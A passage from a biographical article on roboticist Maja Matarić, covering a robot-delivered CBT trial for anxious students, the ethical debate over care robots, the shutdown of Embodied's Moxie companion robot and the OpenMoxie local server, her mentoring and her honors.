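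Here the researchers did test the difference between the groups over time, and it was significant for both measures. But Blossom spoke aloud and the chatbot was silent, so the effect might come from the robot's voice as well as its body. It is also unclear how much disclosure itself helps, since the worksheet students had nobody to confide in and their distress fell the most.

### A larger trial

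The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is funding a longer program of this research from August 2024 to July 2028, with Matarić as principal investigator (NIH, 2024). DecenTrialz's *Personalized AI-Driven Models in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety* lists the National Institute of Mental Health as a collaborating sponsor of the resulting trial.

The lab first rebuilt its system, as Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*. The robot speaks and moves, a website runs on the student's own laptop, and cloud servers store data and connect the two. Fifteen students and 15 therapists commented on an early version. Then 103 students with at least mild anxiety symptoms each completed three exercises in a single session of about 90 minutes. Stress, anxiety and negative mood all fell, and stress and negative mood fell after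 every exercise.

The study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out that sitting quietly in a room for an hour and a half would have had some of the same effect. Kian and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the system works as a treatment. They mainly wanted to know whether people could use it, and the students gave it 78.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, a "good" score.

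Four women then took a Blossom home for six weeks. All four ran into technical faults, such as lost data or a robot that would not connect. Even so, the three who completed the usability scale rated the system between 85 and 90. One said she mostly looked at the laptop while typing and was unsure whether she was dealing with the robot or the website. Students in the laboratory had also asked to talk to Blossom instead of typing, and the team has since added speech.

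In another USC study, *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models For Well-Being Support* (2025), a robot held spoken conversations with 11 students, asking them to share two things they were grateful for and two personal achievements.

The full trial started on March 30, 2026. The plan has sometimes been given as 120 students, but the registry entry, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, has a target of 140. Each student will do daily CBT exercises at home with a robot for six weeks, in one of three randomly assigned groups:

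- The robot adapts to preferences that the student states.
- The robot adapts through machine learning from what it sees and hears of the student.
- The robot does not adapt.

The main measures include how many words students speak to the robot, how many days they use it, how distressed they are and how strong they feel their working relationship with it is. Although the researchers are studying anxiety, they list a standard anxiety questionnaire under "other outcomes".

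Because all three groups get a robot, the trial can show whether personalization helps but not whether a robot is better than a worksheet, which the 2024 study also left open. Ignatova (2026), in *[UG/MS/PhD] Advance Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Tools*, was recruiting for the research in June 2026. The trial has no results yet, and the last participants should finish in August 2028.

### Augmenting care or replacing it

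In a 2017 *Science Robotics* article, "Socially assistive robotics: Human augmentation versus automation", Matarić explained what she thinks such robots are for. According to A11y Paradise's *Socially Assistive Robotics*, her goal is to strengthen people's abilities and independence without replacing their caregivers. Feil-Seifer and Matarić had already expressed this idea in the 2005 paper, where they wrote that nothing could replace human teachers, but that a robot might take over spelling and arithmetic drills, leaving a teacher more time for individual students.

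Part of the case for socially assistive robots is a shortage of caregivers, the "care gap" Matarić discussed with Nash (2018) in *Socially Assistive Robots with Maja Matarić*. Another part is the kind of help patients need. A stroke patient recovers by moving the weak arm, so a robot that did the patient's chores would remove the reason to practice. The patient needs encouragement through hundreds of repetitions, and at home there is often nobody to give it.

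Critics doubt that robots will stay in this supporting role. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots in elder care would probably reduce residents' human contact, because institutions face pressure to save money. Amanda and Noel Sharkey raised the same concern in 2012, and added that a robot that appears to care about people may deceive them. Sherry Turkle of MIT has warned that people grow attached to machines that only simulate feeling.

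Feil-Seifer and Matarić discussed these concerns in a 2011 article on the field's ethics in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*. They accepted that attachment, deception and loss of human contact are risks, and used principles from medical ethics to weigh them against the benefits. A user who has grown fond of a robot may suffer when it breaks or is taken away. Some children later experienced this when Embodied, a company Matarić co-founded, closed and left the future of its robot Moxie in doubt.

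This answer is reasonable for robot design but weaker on displacement. Whatever the designer intends, a hospital or insurer decides whether a robot adds to a nurse's time or replaces some of it. The lab's studies offer little evidence on this, because they compared robots with screens, chatbots and worksheets and did not measure how much human care people received. The 2024 CBT study involved no therapist. Kian and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend including therapists in later work.

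Attachment is harder to prevent through design because the method partly depends on it. In the abstract of her 2017 AAAS talk, *Socially Assistive Robotics*, Matarić wrote that people readily ascribe intention, personality and emotion to robots, and that the field uses the resulting engagement. In the current trial, a stronger bond with the robot counts as a good outcome.

The students described different responses to Blossom. One called it "a friend or a pet". Another reported going to a best friend about problems long put off, after Blossom advised talking to people who really cared. The study ended after 15 days, too soon to show which of these responses would last.

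## Industry work, mentoring and honors

In 2016 Matarić co-founded Embodied, Inc., with Paolo Pirjanian, a former NASA roboticist who had spent 1999 as a postdoctoral researcher under her supervision. He was chief executive, and she was chief science officer until November 2018, according to her 2025 CV. The company later sold a robot for children to keep, whereas her lab's home studies placed robots with families or students for a few weeks at a time.

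### Moxie

Embodied's robot, Moxie, was blue, battery-powered and about 35 centimeters tall. It held conversations with a child, and its activities included reading and "daily missions". According to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, the company designed it particularly for children "with special social and emotional needs". Pirjanian told Fortune (2021) that Embodied had started with children because it could have the most impact there.

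In *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*, Ackerman recalled that several earlier companies making social robots for the home had reached high valuations, sold few robots and shut down. Embodied planned to try Moxie with a limited group of families and begin general shipping by October 2020. *Time* magazine named Moxie one of that year's best inventions.

Moxie had much in common with the lab's research. Caitlyn Clabaugh, who led the Kiwi study, joined Embodied after finishing her doctorate in December 2018. But Kiwi taught mathematics, so its results are a poor guide to whether a talking robot improves a child's social skills.

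Matarić had given up her executive post almost two years before Moxie's planned shipping date. Some of the robot's design may date from her time at the company, but Pirjanian ran the company when it launched and sold the robot, and when it closed. By then she was connected to it as a co-founder, a title her CV still gave in the present tense in January 2025.

### The shutdown

Embodied told its customers in December 2024 that it was closing. Its *Closing FAQs* attributed the closure to a failed funding round, in which the lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported on December 10 that every Moxie would probably stop working within days.

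The robots depended on the company's servers for their main functions, so even an undamaged Moxie would no longer talk or play. Families had paid several hundred dollars or more for one. Embodied offered no refunds, but said that if it found a buyer for the company or its assets, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Repairs and the parents' app would also end. The company promised to delete the personal data it held, but if the business were sold, the buyer would receive that data.

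Embodied also supplied a letter to help parents explain the news, written as if from the "Global Robotics Lab", the fictional organization that had sent Moxie to live with children in the robot's backstory. Some children took the news badly. Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026), which excerpts a feature by Sara Harrison for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes a child wailing "I don't want her to leave" and a parent who called an autistic child "devastated". In another video, described in Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*, an owner asked Moxie whether to keep it on a shelf once it was off. Moxie, still encouraging a bond that Embodied knew would soon end, said it liked the idea because they could then "keep chatting".

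Such videos show that some children were deeply attached, but not how many, because families whose children weren't upset had little reason to post one. *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) argues that losing such a companion is much harder on children than on adults, and that existing law doesn't adequately cover companion robots. It uses Moxie as an example to argue that more parties should share responsibility for children's safety.

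Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, studied the shutdown as a case of what they call offboarding. They argue that companies often plan a child's first meetings with a robot carefully but give far less thought to the last ones. Because Embodied had no structured way to end the relationship, parents had to manage the technical problems, the explanations and the grief. Cagiltay and colleagues recommend that designers plan for a healthy separation as part of the product.

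Feil-Seifer and Matarić had warned in 2011 that losing a robot could distress its user. In a study, researchers can at least tell a family at the start when the robot will leave. Moxie's owners had no such date, and the company's terms of service allowed it to stop the service at any time without notice.

### A server at home

In its closing notice, Embodied told customers that nobody could reproduce Moxie's cloud services locally. Within weeks, former members of its technical team were trying to do so. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots To The Open Source* reported that Pirjanian had announced OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a family's own computer and replaces the company's servers.

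To use it, an owner had to follow three steps:

1. Connect Moxie to the internet and install one last software update, which allowed the robot to work with a different server.
2. Install OpenMoxie on a computer at home.
3. Set up the robot to use that computer.

Embodied warned in its *OpenMoxie Release* that its servers would close by January 30, 2025, and that a Moxie without the update would then stop working. The company offered no technical support and referred people to a Reddit forum. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, which argues for end-of-life standards in robotics, confirms that the servers closed on that date and that features such as daily missions and reading could continue through OpenMoxie.

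This was better than the closing notice had led families to expect, at least for those who knew how to run a server. Embodied said it was still looking for a long-term "home" for Moxie, but no buyer appears to have come forward.

### Matarić on the market

After her 2024 award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, Matarić discussed the market for socially assistive robots in *Personalizing Interactions*, an interview in *Communications of the ACM*. She said that these robots have to be affordable, safe and accessible, and that the consumer market had "no such platforms". She did not mention Embodied. She thought investors overlooked such robots because automating manufacturing interested them more, and said that NIH rarely funded technology for health interventions.

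One of Matarić's stories suggests that lack of investment is only part of the problem. An older participant in a study found the robot cute but asked why it could do less than an iPad, and a family choosing what to buy might well ask the same thing.

In the interview, she also made a stronger case for robots over screens than her lab's evidence supported. She said that college students who had a robot in their dorms had measurably reduced their distress and those who had a chatbot had not, but she left out the worksheet group, whose distress fell the most.

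As an alternative to commercial products, her lab redesigned Blossom, a robot from Guy Hoffman's group at Cornell University, as a kit whose parts anyone with a 3D printer can make. She put the cost at about $230, not including the cover, which the builder sews or crochets. The design is open source, so no company can withdraw it. The therapy system in the lab's current trial, however, depends on cloud servers, as Moxie did.

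### Google

In July 2022, Matarić became a visiting researcher at Google Brain, working one day a week. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. Her visiting post ended that July, and in August she became a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, on sabbatical from USC.

No public record found for her time there gives the date she left or describes what she worked on. Her CV listed the job as current in January 2025, as does the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' undated profile, *Maja J. Matarić*. An encyclopedia biography, *Maja Matarić*, describes a two-year sabbatical, which would have ended around August 2025. Her lab's papers reveal little about her work there, since its therapy study from those years used a model from OpenAI, a competitor.

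### Students

By January 2025, 23 students had completed doctorates at USC under Matarić, and eight more were working toward one. Her CV lists later jobs for almost all the graduates. Six were professors, including Monica Nicolescu and David Feil-Seifer at the University of Nevada, Reno, and Odest Jenkins and Emily Mower at the University of Michigan. Fifteen worked outside universities. Chris Jones was chief technology officer of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Ross Mead had founded the company Semio. Brian Gerkey and Nathan Koenig held senior posts at Open Robotics.

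Several of her doctoral students started with her as undergraduates. Dani Goldberg, who wrote his honors thesis in her lab at Brandeis, became her first doctoral graduate at USC in 2001. Elaine Short came for a summer in 2009, returned for a doctorate and became an assistant professor at Tufts University. Nathan Dennler also first came for a summer, in 2018, and received his doctorate in 2024. Undergraduates have also led some of the lab's research. One was Shomik Jain, first author of the 2020 paper on detecting when children lose interest in a robot.

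The total number of undergraduates is uncertain. Matarić's CV gives more than 300, while *Maja Matarić Elected to the NAE*, from the magazine of USC's Viterbi School of Engineering, gives nearly a thousand. Both documents date from the same year, so the figures presumably count different things.

Research grants paid for some of Matarić's mentoring. The National Science Foundation (NSF) lets researchers request small additions to a grant so that undergraduates or schoolteachers can join the project. Her CV lists more than 30 of these additions, worth $650 to $20,000 each, many of them attached to her stroke and autism research.

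### Schools and a textbook

Her work with schools began in 2003, when she started bringing robots to an elementary school assembly in South Pasadena, near Los Angeles. The event grew into an annual family night. She helped develop summer robotics courses there for fifth to eighth graders in 2008, an after-school program in 2011 and an elective class in 2013. Teachers took a training course and then ran the classes themselves.

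At USC she led a program that brought 12 middle school teachers to campus each summer. The teachers worked in pairs in research labs and took classes on how to teach science and engineering. Since 2014 another program has placed high school students with engineering faculty for the summer. The annual robotics open house, which began in 2010, has drawn up to 2,000 visitors. In 2019 she combined the engineering school's programs into one K-12 STEM Center, which she led until December 2022. These figures don't show how many students chose engineering as a result.

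Matarić also wrote an introductory textbook, *The Robotics Primer*, which MIT Press published in 2007. It is the text for the USC course she developed, in which students build robots from LEGO kits and enter them in a contest. School and university teachers also use the book. iRobot supported a free workbook of programming exercises, which came out in August 2007. Her January 2025 CV still lists a second edition as in development and "expected in 2024".

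She also started a database of women in US robotics research. According to Robohub, its purpose was to ensure that anyone filling a job or conference panel, or looking for someone to interview, could find a woman in the field. The database inspired similar projects in Canada.

### Honors

| Honor | Year | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| NSF CAREER grant | 1996 | Plans for research and teaching by faculty early in their careers |
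| Fellow, American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | 2007 | Contributions to science or its use |
| Fellow, IEEE, the electrical engineers' society | 2010 or 2011 | Outstanding work in engineering; at most 0.1 percent of voting members a year |
| Presidential Award for Excellence in Science, Mathematics, and Engineering Mentoring (PAESMEM) | 2011, sometimes given as 2009 | Mentoring, especially of people from underrepresented groups |
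| Anita Borg Institute Women of Vision Award | 2013 | Innovation by a woman in technology |
| Fellow, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 2016 or 2017 | Sustained contributions to AI |
| Fellow, ACM | 2020 | Achievements in computing or service to the field |
| Member, American Academy of Arts and Sciences | 2023 | Distinction in scholarship, the arts or public life |
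| ACM Athena Lecturer | 2024–2025 | Fundamental research in computer science by a woman |
| ACM Eugene L. Lawler Award | 2024 | Humanitarian uses of computing |
| Member, National Academy of Engineering (NAE) | 2025 | Outstanding achievement in engineering |
| MassRobotics Medal | 2025 | A woman's research in robotics |

The CAREER grant was worth $213,656 and supported research on how robots could learn by imitation. NSF chooses its nominees for the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers (PECASE), which rewards early-career research, from among the holders of these grants. PECASE is therefore easy to confuse with Matarić's own presidential award, PAESMEM, which is for mentoring. Her CV lists PAESMEM and mentions PECASE only as an award to her former student Jenkins. USC and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences also credit her with PAESMEM.

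Most of the conflicting dates in biographies of Matarić are a year apart, usually because an award's official year differs from the year it was announced. ACM announced its 2020 fellows, including Matarić, in January 2021. IEEE names its fellows late in one year, and the title takes effect the following January. The two dates for the AAAI fellowship may have a similar explanation. The Lawler Award is for 2024, but USC Viterbi's *Maja Matarić Receives 2024 ACM Eugene L. Lawler Award* (2025) appeared in May 2025, so some biographies list the award under 2025. The two-year difference for PAESMEM probably has the same cause, since presidential awards can take a long time to announce.

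Most of her recent honors are for socially assistive robotics. ACM gave her the Lawler Award for pioneering the field. The NAE elected her in February 2025, citing her contributions to socially assistive robotics and human-robot interaction. That spring, she received the MassRobotics Robotics Medal, which Amazon Robotics sponsors, at a robotics conference in Atlanta, according to Control Design's *MassRobotics awards 2025 Robotics Medal award* (2025).

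Coverage of the Athena award gave more space to her earlier career. Wessling (2024) included her work on robot teams and repeated the claim that Toto was the first robot of its kind. After her election to the NAE, Matarić thanked Rodney Brooks, who was already a member, for his "intellectual fearlessness and reinvention". Biographies updated in 2026 list no major honors after 2025.
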